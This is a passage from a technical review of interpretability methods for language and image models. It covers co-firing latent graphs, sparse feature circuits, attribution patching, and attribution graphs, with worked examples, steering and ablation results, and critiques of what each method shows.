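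The researchers build a graph for each prompt as described in the previous section. They take the five strongest latents at each token and link those in adjacent layers whose activations correlate above 0.9. After they delete the latents that fire often in general text, the graph splits into components, which are sets of latents connected by paths of edges, regardless of edge direction.

They then ablate each component and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the component for China, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, Madrid, Warsaw and Rome.

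The researchers had to choose the final components partly by hand because the automatic labels were unreliable. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included latents labelled as about Scotland. For the country task, they picked components whose ablation changed the answers in a sensible way. That did not work for the other two tasks, so they merged several influential components instead. For countries and translations, they kept only the latents that recurred in every prompt with the same concept or relation.

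To steer the model, they asked the questions in a new format, set the components for the question's own concept or relation to zero, and raised those for a different one to a fixed fraction of their highest observed activation. When the question was about China's capital, replacing China with Nigeria in this way produced "Abuja". Replacing "capital" with "language" produced "Chinese", and replacing both produced "English", Nigeria's official language. Success means that the model gave the answer for the substituted concept or relation:

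| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Country facts worked equally well in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Replacing the relation worked much less well for verbs, succeeding 81% of the time when the target was the verb's first letter, 31% when it was capitalisation, and never when it was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Most verb failures produced gibberish or irrelevant text, whereas country failures were usually half right, such as the capital of the wrong country. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle relations such as antonyms, in which case a co-firing graph of latents would not find them.

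The rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported each rate at the most successful one. The useful range can be narrow. Concept steering for countries worked in 96% of cases at a strength of 0.10, but in 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. In 12 of the 270 concept cases for countries, the original answer was already the target, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro and the answer key gives English as the language of Nigeria, the UK and the US. Without these cases, the 96% rate would still be about 95%.

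Two further experiments support the use of groups. In the first, the researchers steered the country task with only one latent for each concept or relation, the one whose ablation changed the output most. They succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, against 96%, 93% and 90% with whole components. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over many latents. The gap of 10 to 15 points supports this, although steering with single latents still succeeded in most cases. The researchers list steering strengths only for the components, and a single latent may need a stronger push than a group does. They also didn't test groups of the same size chosen another way, such as the latents with the largest individual effects. The experiment therefore favours groups over single latents but doesn't show that co-firing is the best way to form them.

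The second experiment tests whether ablating a component damages unrelated abilities. The researchers removed components from one task and measured accuracy on all three, leaving out questions about the very thing they had removed:

| Components removed from | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
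| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components are quite specific, but the verb components are not, since removing them made the model get more than a quarter of the country questions wrong. All three tasks are short questions that the model always answers correctly when no components are removed, so the test could miss damage to its performance on longer or harder text.

The researchers also tried the method on transcoders. They lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7, skipped the step that removes common latents, and steered the target language of translations. The best result was 27%, against 98% with autoencoders. On some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the most active transcoder latents without changing the answer, which they attributed partly to information in the reconstruction error. Another explanation may be pass-through, which would let a component of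 autoencoder latents remove the same "French" direction at every depth, while transcoder latents cover only what the MLPs add.

### What the steering results establish

Deng and colleagues established that their components have a causal effect on the model's answers. Whether the edges inside a component are causal is a separate question, and ablating the whole component cannot answer it. Suppose a component contains latents A, B and C in successive layers, and together they add 6 to the model's score for "Beijing". They could do so in different ways:

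| How the group works | Loss from ablating A alone | Loss from ablating all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent adds 2 to the score by itself | 2 | 6 |
| A drives B, B drives C, and only C adds to the score | 6 | 6 |

The co-firing graph is the same in both cases, with an edge from A to B and another from B to C. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to ablate A and see whether B and C switch off. Deng and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, but measured the effect on the output and not on the other latents in the component.

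The arrows are not evidence of influence either. Correlation is symmetric, so the researchers point every arrow from the earlier layer to the later one. Influence between two residual-stream dictionaries on a fixed text could only run in that direction, but the rule would draw the same arrow between unrelated latents. O'Neill and colleagues, who built their families of latents from scientific abstracts, use a different rule. They draw an edge where two latents share enough of their activations, keep the strongest links that connect the latents without loops, and point each arrow from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less. Their arrows run from general topics to specific ones, and none could represent influence because all the latents come from a single dictionary.

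The short prompts make the edges even weaker evidence of causal interaction. As the previous section explained, two latents that fire only on the same single token of a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not one affects the other. Each country prompt names its country once. If the five strongest latents on "China" at each of Gemma's 26 layers fire nowhere else in the prompt, each gets an edge to all five in the next layer, which makes 5 × 5 × 25 = 625 edges even if no latent affects another.

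Latents can also differ somewhat and still pass the threshold. If, in a 30-token prompt, A has an activation of 8 on "China" and 0 elsewhere, and B has 5 on "China", 1 on the next word and 0 elsewhere, their correlation is 0.98. If B's activation on the next word is 3 instead, the correlation drops to 0.85 and the edge disappears. The evidence is a little better for relations, because a phrase such as "capital city" appears four times in each prompt, giving two unrelated latents more chances to differ.

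A concept component may therefore be close to a list of the rare latents that respond to a word. That would explain why the capital prompt and the currency prompt gave identical components for China, which the paper presents as evidence that components are consistent across contexts. It would also explain why eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, where the word's identity is already available. To check how much the graph adds, the researchers could have steered with such a list, made without computing any correlations.

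As the paper describes the procedure, the researchers replaced the vector at each layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error. Losing the error could disturb the model whichever latents they ablated, which could have cast doubt on the causal effect. But removing the country components left accuracy on verbs at 100%, so this disturbance was too small to account for the targeted changes.

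### Whether control of a group is enough

The best reply to these objections is that a user may not need the edges. Someone who wants a model to stop discussing a subject, or to answer in another language, needs to know which latents to change and how that will affect the output. Deng and colleagues likewise present their method as a lightweight way to analyse and steer a model without tracing full circuits, and they have shown that it works for the country task.

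Working with groups can even reveal effects that tests of single units miss. Shilov and colleagues give the clearest example, although they studied MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, not latents. On each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's top prediction and kept the five highest in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together among these top contributors far more often than chance would predict, then clustered the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons. The links therefore show which neurons contribute to predictions together, which is a stricter condition than firing together.

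One of the groups has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", ablating these six changed the model's predictions a great deal, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. The predictions barely changed, with a median divergence of 0.053, when the researchers ablated all 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers except the six and four others that rank among the most important neurons on more than 20% of prompts. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

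This is a better test than the one Deng and colleagues ran, because it checks whether a group is sufficient as well as necessary, and because the test prompts were separate from those used to find the groups. But only 10.3% of held-out prompts had a group that accounted for what even one layer contributed to the prediction. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Shilov and colleagues think some of the remaining computation may not be concentrated in a few neurons. They also didn't test any edges between the neurons in a group. The finding that any one of the six "an" neurons is dispensable suggests that they may push the prediction in the same direction without affecting one another.

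Larger groups are not always better for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as the researchers added more of the latents ranked most relevant to the goal, because the extra latents had unwanted effects. Adding latents whose directions resembled those of the best ones did help. O'Neill and colleagues tested their families in a search engine for scientific papers by turning topics in a query up or down and asking a language model to identify the change from the results. Changing a whole family worked about as well as changing a single latent. Turning a family down worked better than rewriting the query in words, but turning one up did not, perhaps because promoting a broad topic does not require activating all its subtopics. The advantage of groups that Deng and colleagues found for countries may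 therefore not carry over to other uses.

Users who rely on groups also have to find out by trial where the groups fail. The method that steered translation between languages 98% of the time never steered the model to a past tense, and nothing in the co-firing graph indicated this difference beforehand. When removing the country components lowered translation accuracy to 93%, Deng and colleagues could only suggest that the two tasks share some information about countries and languages. To test this, they would have to intervene on one task's components and measure the effect on the other task's latents.

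## Sparse feature circuits, whose edges come from interventions and gradients

The researchers in the previous section built their graphs from firing counts and intervened afterwards, if at all. Marks and colleagues instead build theirs, called sparse feature circuits, from the estimated effects of interventions. They include a latent only if they estimate that changing it would change a chosen behaviour of the model, and they draw an edge between two latents only if they estimate that the change passes from one to the other.

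They therefore need a behaviour to begin with and a number that measures it. One of their examples is verb agreement. After "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The score is

S = log P("are") − log P("is")

which is negative when the model prefers "is". "The teacher" is the clean prompt, and "The teachers" is the patch prompt, which supplies the values for the intervention.

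### The indirect effect of one latent

The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activation a of a latent on each. In a third run, on the clean prompt, the researcher sets the latent to its patch value and lets the model recompute everything that comes later. The latent's indirect effect is the change in the score:

IE = S(clean | do(a = a_patch)) − S(clean)

Suppose a latent for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and the clean score is −3. If setting the latent to 4 raises the score to −1, its indirect effect is 2.

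Using a pair of prompts limits the circuit to latents whose activations differ between them. A latent that responds to any word for a profession fires equally on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing and it stays out of the circuit. Setting it to zero could well have changed the score, because the model might need to know that the subject is a person. When there is no natural second prompt, Marks and colleagues set latents to zero instead.

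Computing indirect effects exactly takes one run of the model for every latent at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Dictionaries usually have more latents than the model has neurons, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

### One gradient or ten

The cheaper estimate is attribution patching. The gradient g(a) is the rate at which the score changes as the latent's activation changes. If the score followed a straight line, then

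S(a_patch) ≈ S(a_clean) + g(a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

and subtracting the clean score gives

IE ≈ g(a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

A single backward pass computes the gradients for all latents, so two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every latent.

The estimate can be wrong when the score does not change linearly with the latent's activation. Suppose the plural latent, with activation a, affects the score only through a later latent b = ReLU(a − 2), and the score rises by 3 for each unit of b. Raising a from 0 to 4 raises b from 0 to 2 and the score by 6. But at a = 0 the later latent is off and a small change in a does not turn it on, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives an effect of 0.

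Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/10) × [sum of g(α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch)] × (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

In the example the ten points are 4, 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0.4. Five of them lie above 2, where the gradient is 3, so the average is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The table adds two further cases:

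| Change | True effect | One gradient | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rises from 0 to 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a falls from 4 to 0 | −6 | −12 | −4.8 |
| An attention score falls from 6 to 0 | −0.50 | −0.015 | −0.57 |

The last row shows a failure that Kramár and colleagues often found. An attention head converts its scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. If one token's score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and hardly moves when the score changes slightly. In the example, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts almost no change. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

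They also found that effects can cancel. If a latent raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0, the estimated total is zero. Two of the worst misses in their tests had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. To address this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results.

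Even with both corrections, they use the estimates only to rank candidates. They then actually patch the top candidates to remove false positives, and patch random groups of the rest to bound what the ranking missed.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents but too low for those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much closer, so they used that method. The extra computation grows with the depth of the model because latents that depend on one another need separate passes.

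### What an edge measures

An edge connects an earlier latent u to a later latent d. To find its weight, the researchers hold every node between the two at its clean value, set u to its patch value and work out what d would become. They then put that value of d into the clean run. The weight is the resulting change in the score, which they estimate as a product of three factors:

edge(u → d) ≈ (∂S/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, with the nodes in between held fixed) × (u_patch − u_clean)

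Suppose u rises by 4, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.3 to the score. The edge from u to d has weight 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6. Now suppose each unit of u also adds 1 to a latent v between u and d, and each unit of v adds 0.25 to d. Each unit of u now adds 0.75 to d in total, which would give the edge a weight of 0.9. Holding v fixed keeps the weight at 0.6, and the remaining 0.3 is attributed to the path through v.

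The middle factor, which makes the edge a measure of influence, is the rate at which d would change if someone changed u and kept the text the same. It does not depend on firing counts, so latents that never fire on the same token can still have a strong edge. In the earlier example of a common cause, B's activation does not depend on A, so the middle factor and the edge are both zero, however often the two fire together.

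The first factor makes the edge depend on the task. If d doesn't affect the score, the edge from u to d is zero even when u controls d completely. A missing edge in a circuit for verb agreement therefore doesn't mean that the two latents never interact.

An edge between two residual-stream latents in adjacent layers reflects very little computation, because holding fixed everything that attention and the MLP add leaves only the pass-through described earlier. The threshold problem also applies here, because the formula takes gradients only at the clean values. An edge into a latent that is inactive on the clean prompt is therefore zero, even if the latent would fire on the patch prompt.

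### Keeping the error in the graph

Because the dictionaries reconstruct the model's vectors imperfectly, Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error ε as a node, with an indirect effect and edges like any latent. In their Pythia-70M dictionaries, the error accounts for 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the location in the model.

The researchers treat the reconstruction error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to the latents. If the software recomputed the error while taking gradients, raising a latent would add its direction to the reconstruction and subtract the same direction from the error. The sum would stay the same, so every latent would appear to have no effect.

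Error nodes let a circuit account for behaviour that the dictionary missed, but nobody can interpret them. Each one is also a whole vector, a much bigger unit than a single latent or neuron. The researchers therefore tested their circuits again without the error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes badly disrupted the model, while removing only those of the attention and MLP outputs disrupted it less.

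### Verb agreement in two small models

The main test used four types of sentence, with openings ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". In the second example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not with the nearer noun "managers". Marks and colleagues built a circuit for each type and tested it on sentences they had not used to build it.

Their faithfulness score is the share of the model's performance that a circuit C preserves by itself:

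faithfulness(C) = (S(C) − S(∅)) / (S(full) − S(∅))

S(full) is the average score of the intact model. For S(C), the researchers fix every node outside the circuit at its average value, and for S(∅) they do this to all nodes. If the intact model scores 4, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. Completeness tests whether the circuit leaves anything out. It is the faithfulness of the rest of the model without the circuit, and is ideally zero.

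These were the results when the study appeared in 2024 and, with Gemma added, in 2025:

| Model | Nodes in the latent circuit, for most of the performance | Neurons needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The counts in the middle column include error nodes, which biases the comparison in favor of latents. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early latents tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different ones. When they tested completeness, removing a few nodes from the latent circuits destroyed the models' performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. The same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

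For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", the researchers labelled smaller circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause about the subject begins and ends, and attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. This is a plausible account of how the models find the right verb, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it recovers about a fifth of the model's performance.

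Faithfulness doesn't test the edges either. The researchers fix the nodes outside the circuit but leave every connection among the remaining nodes intact, including those too weak to appear in the graph, so a circuit with the right latents would get the same score even if its edges were wrong.

### When the training data are correlated

In an experiment they call SHIFT, Marks and colleagues show how correlations in the training data affect a causal graph. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses. The training labels therefore matched gender as well as they matched profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

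The classifier got the profession right in 61.9% of cases, while its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%. These figures imply that, for male nurses and female professors, it went with gender about three times in four. It had learned to use both profession and gender but relied mostly on gender.

The circuit for this classifier contained 67 latents. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as a latent for female-related words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero. In a further step they retrained the classifier on the same biased data, with the latents still switched off. "Worst group" in the table is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

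| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random latents removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 irrelevant latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Since half the test biographies were of women, 50% in the gender column means the classifier ignores gender. Random removal is a weak control because most latents chosen at random seldom fire, so removing them does nothing. In Gemma, removing 43 of the circuit's 46 latents raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, but retraining raised it to 92.9%.

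The gender latents belonged in the original circuit because the classifier did use them. Intervening on latents separates those that affect the answer from those that only fire alongside them, but it does not show whether the classifier should rely on them. Here a person had to decide that the classifier should ignore the pronouns in a biography.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too simple to demonstrate much about circuits. A classifier trained on another model's word embeddings, using the biased data with gender-related tokens deleted, reached 92.7% on unbiased data, against 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data from the start. If deleting these tokens works as well, SHIFT's result is weak evidence that circuits are needed.

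Deleting words works only if someone suspects gender bias beforehand, whereas a circuit could reveal a bias nobody was looking for. The experiment did not test this advantage, because the researchers who judged the latents had created the bias themselves. It also didn't use the circuit's edges, since SHIFT requires only a list of influential latents.

### Testing and training the connections themselves

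In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and try to make each output latent depend on only a few input latents. They measure dependence with the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output latent changes with each input latent. These rates are the same kind as the middle factor in the edge formula, but the Jacobian doesn't involve a score, so it isn't tied to a chosen task.

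Dictionaries with 32,000 latents each would give about a billion rates per token. TopK keeps only 32 latents active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 rates can differ from zero. The training loss adds a penalty on their total size:

loss = input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + (λ/k²) × Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

k is the number of active latents and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a well-chosen λ, the dictionaries had far fewer large rates than ordinary dictionaries, with slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores.

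A penalty can produce sparse connections whether or not the model has them, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a model with random weights. The trained model's connections were much sparser, and the penalty had a larger effect on them. This suggests that the dictionaries reflect some structure that the model learned.

They also checked the rates with larger interventions in Pythia-410M. They subtracted 1 from an input latent's activation, which was typically 2.5, and compared the change in an output latent with the change the Jacobian predicted. The two nearly matched in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Many of those pairs presumably had a rate near zero, so the Jacobian predicted almost no change. Even so, gradients appear reliable across a single MLP. The method covers only one MLP at a time and leaves out attention, where Kramár and colleagues found the worst errors.

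In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) test edges by removing them. They rank all connections between two dictionaries by integrated gradients and keep only the strongest n. Each later latent is then computed from the earlier latents still connected to it, with the other earlier latents set to zero. They measure how far the model's predictions move from the original, repeat this for many values of n, and take the area under the resulting curve. A small area means a few connections are enough to keep the predictions close to the original.

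They mainly tested on a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Overall, Jacobian autoencoders scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK ones across the MLPs, but they did worse in the first and last layers. The team also designed the staircase autoencoder, which lets each layer's dictionary reuse the latents of all earlier layers, so a latent that merely passes through a layer need not reappear as a new one.

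Whether the staircase design helps depends on the measure. Across whole transformer blocks, its area was 29% larger than for ordinary dictionaries, which is worse, but 63% smaller relative to the number of possible connections. Staircase dictionaries have more possible connections because they are bigger, and Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score. In GPT-2 small, the design scored 38.7% better on the relative measure. These results favour staircase dictionaries if the goal is for only a small fraction of possible connections to matter, but not clearly if the goal is a graph with few edges to read.

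## Attribution graphs, which trace direct effects on one prompt

The edges of a sparse feature circuit are estimates, because they use a gradient to approximate what happens inside each MLP, where a latent can switch on partway through a change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this approximation by replacing the MLPs with transcoder latents and holding fixed every other part of the model that doesn't respond in proportion to its input. They can then compute the direct effect of one latent on the score of a later one exactly, as a simple product. An attribution graph explains a next token on a single prompt and needs no contrasting prompt.

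### From the model to a graph

The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, so the predicted output of the MLP at layer 5 is the sum of the contributions of the active latents in layers 1 to 5.

Researchers could run the model with these predictions in place of its MLPs, but with the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model (10 million latents), this version chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer.

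For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" in three steps:

1. They substitute the transcoder's predictions for the MLP outputs.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, the weights that each attention head puts on the tokens. They also store the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale a vector before the next part of the model reads it. The local model reuses these numbers instead of computing its own.
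3. At every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the MLP's true output minus the predicted one.

On this prompt, the local model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. The error terms guarantee this however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. The researchers compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. To test the mechanism, they have to change something in both models and compare the effects.

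### What an edge measures

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The factor w adds up every route from the source's output directions to the target's input direction that passes through the residual stream and attention heads but not through another latent. The part that runs only through the residual stream is the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. The part that runs through attention depends on the stored patterns.

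Because every route is linear, a latent's score before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a latent t has four inputs:

| Source | Activation | w | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, on the same token | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Latent B, on an earlier token | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The token itself | | | 0.3 |
| An error term | | | −0.4 |

The score is 2.0. If t has a threshold of 1.2, it fires with an activation of 2.0. Ablating A lowers the score by exactly 1.5, to 0.5, below the threshold, so t switches off and its activation falls by 2.0. The edge gives the exact change in the score but not in the activation, because the threshold is still nonlinear. Selecting the k largest scores in a TopK dictionary is also nonlinear.

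In an attribution graph, as in a sparse feature circuit, a common cause alone creates no edge between two latents. Unlike in a sparse feature circuit, an edge into latent t doesn't depend on whether t affects the answer. Researchers consider t's effect on the answer only when they prune the graph.

A single backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges, so the computation grows with the number of active latents in the prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open implementation that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

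### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the predicted token along all paths. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so each node's input shares add up to 1. In the example, the absolute values of t's inputs add up to 2.8, so A's share is 1.5/2.8, or 54%. If t supplies 50% of the output's input, the path from A through t has a strength of 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.27. If A also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.37.

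For the whole graph, with the shares in a matrix M, the influence of every node on every other is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M² adds up the paths with two edges, M³ those with three, and so on. The researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

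Because the ranking uses absolute values, inputs of +5 and −5 both count as highly influential even though they cancel. The ranking therefore measures how much a node is involved, but not whether it helps or hinders the answer.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. They tried to automate this by clustering latents on their output directions or their connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in their paper therefore depend on human judgement as well as the computed edges.

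### Michael Jordan and basketball

Their factual recall example is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The grouped graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through latents that promote the names of sports in general, including basketball and football. The other starts at the name and runs through latents related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

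The groups are loose. The Michael Jordan group includes latents for the name "Michael", latents for other celebrities, and a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the model's answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group. The two groups work in parallel, and both contribute to the answer "basketball".

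A co-firing graph could easily connect them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts ask which sport a famous athlete plays. A latent for famous athletes fires on all 100 and on 100 other prompts, and so does a latent for sport, with no overlap among those others. Counted by prompt, the scores are

J = 100 / (200 + 200 − 100) = 0.33

φ = (10,000 · 100 − 200 · 200) / (200 · 9,800) = 0.49

which would give the pair a strong edge. The question is their common cause. A count by single token might miss the pair, because the two latents respond to different words. The attribution graph can show influence from one word to another, and here it shows little.

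### Do the graphs predict what happens in the real model?

Interventions like these are a weaker test than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge is a linear effect and they keep attention patterns fixed during it. These experiments mainly test indirect effects. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the test is whether C falls too.

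They often set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer. For each group, they also chose the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

They therefore ran broader tests that did not depend on a chosen explanation. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A latent's influence in the graph predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output, which ignores paths through other latents, and then its activation. Paths with several steps therefore carry information about how much a latent matters.

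For each latent they ablated, Ameisen and colleagues then compared the relative change in every downstream latent's activation with the graph's influence scores. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that pairs with more influence in the graph always showed larger changes. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse. But the comparison ignored whether activation rose or fell, and some of the agreement must come from direct edges, which were nearly certain to pass this test. The study used activation as a baseline only for effects on the output, so it doesn't show how well a cruder measure would have ranked the pairs.

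The third test compared the two models as wholes. The researchers made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Their squared difference was about 0.4 of the squared size of the change, as expected for two changes of equal size at that angle (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4).

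The differences grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, but its size could be badly wrong, perhaps because the local model cannot recompute its normalisation. Larger dictionaries didn't help, and their errors in size were worse. So the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers downstream, but much less well further on.

### A test in an image generator

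Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a similar test on FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model that processes text and image in two connected streams. For each of 86 graphs, they ablated the 30 latents with the most influence on the others, one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in the scores of the other 29. Attention patterns could change in response to each ablation, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had kept them fixed.

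The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image latent and 0.55 for those that explain a text latent. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The strongest influences matched the real effects well, but pairs with similar weak or moderate influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect. The graphs came from the team's case studies, not a random sample, but the results suggest that the agreement in Anthropic's tests was not limited to one model or to fixed attention.

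The team also compared graphs directly with co-firing as a way to choose latents. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. To correct such errors, the researchers suppressed one latent for red image regions together with three others, which they chose in different ways. They made 240 images for each method, and an annotator who didn't know the method judged them:

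| How they chose the other three latents | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the "red" latent | 56.2% | 0% |
| Strongest co-firing with it over 48 prompts | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's advantage was that it damaged the object less often, though the gap was smaller when a vision-language model judged the same images. On two other image generators the graph did clearly better. It corrected 81.9% of the images that had shown the wrong colour in FLUX.1 dev, against 62.7% for co-firing, and 65.7% against 41.4% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Co-firing found many of the latents that mattered, but it also picked out more of the latents that the model needed to draw the object.

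The graphs can also include inhibition, which co-firing counts barely capture. Mazur and colleagues trace a latent's score before the threshold is applied, so they can explain why a latent doesn't fire. In the graph of a cat latent, they found a text latent that fires on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat latents. When they suppressed only the dog latents on prompts about dogs, a cat appeared in 1 of 36 images, compared with 13 of 36 when they also inverted the text latent. The two conditions used different intervention strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the text latent's effect.

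### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the researchers take the attention patterns from the original run, an attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. The earlier "Aunt Sally" prompt breaks off after a second "Aunt", and its graph shows that the model copied the name "Sally" but leaves out the more interesting part, which is how the model picked that word to copy. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and includes nothing about 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

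Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy. A head decides how much to attend from one token to another by first computing a score from the residual stream at both. If latents describe each of the two vectors, the score splits into contributions from pairs of latents:

score = Σ aᵢ(attending token) × aⱼ(attended token) × qᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

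where qᵢⱼ is a fixed number for the head and the two latents. If the activations are 2 and 3 and q is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. If either latent is off, the pair adds nothing. This is a causal interaction that an ordinary edge cannot represent, because the effect belongs to two latents jointly, on two different tokens.

According to the method, some heads at the first "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt match latents for first names with latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and so attend to the preceding word. The "Sally" token then has latents that mark it as an aunt's name. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names, specifically those of aunts and uncles, and copy them. To test this, the researchers reduced the aunt-name latents on "Sally" only in the attention computation of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names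 for aunts.

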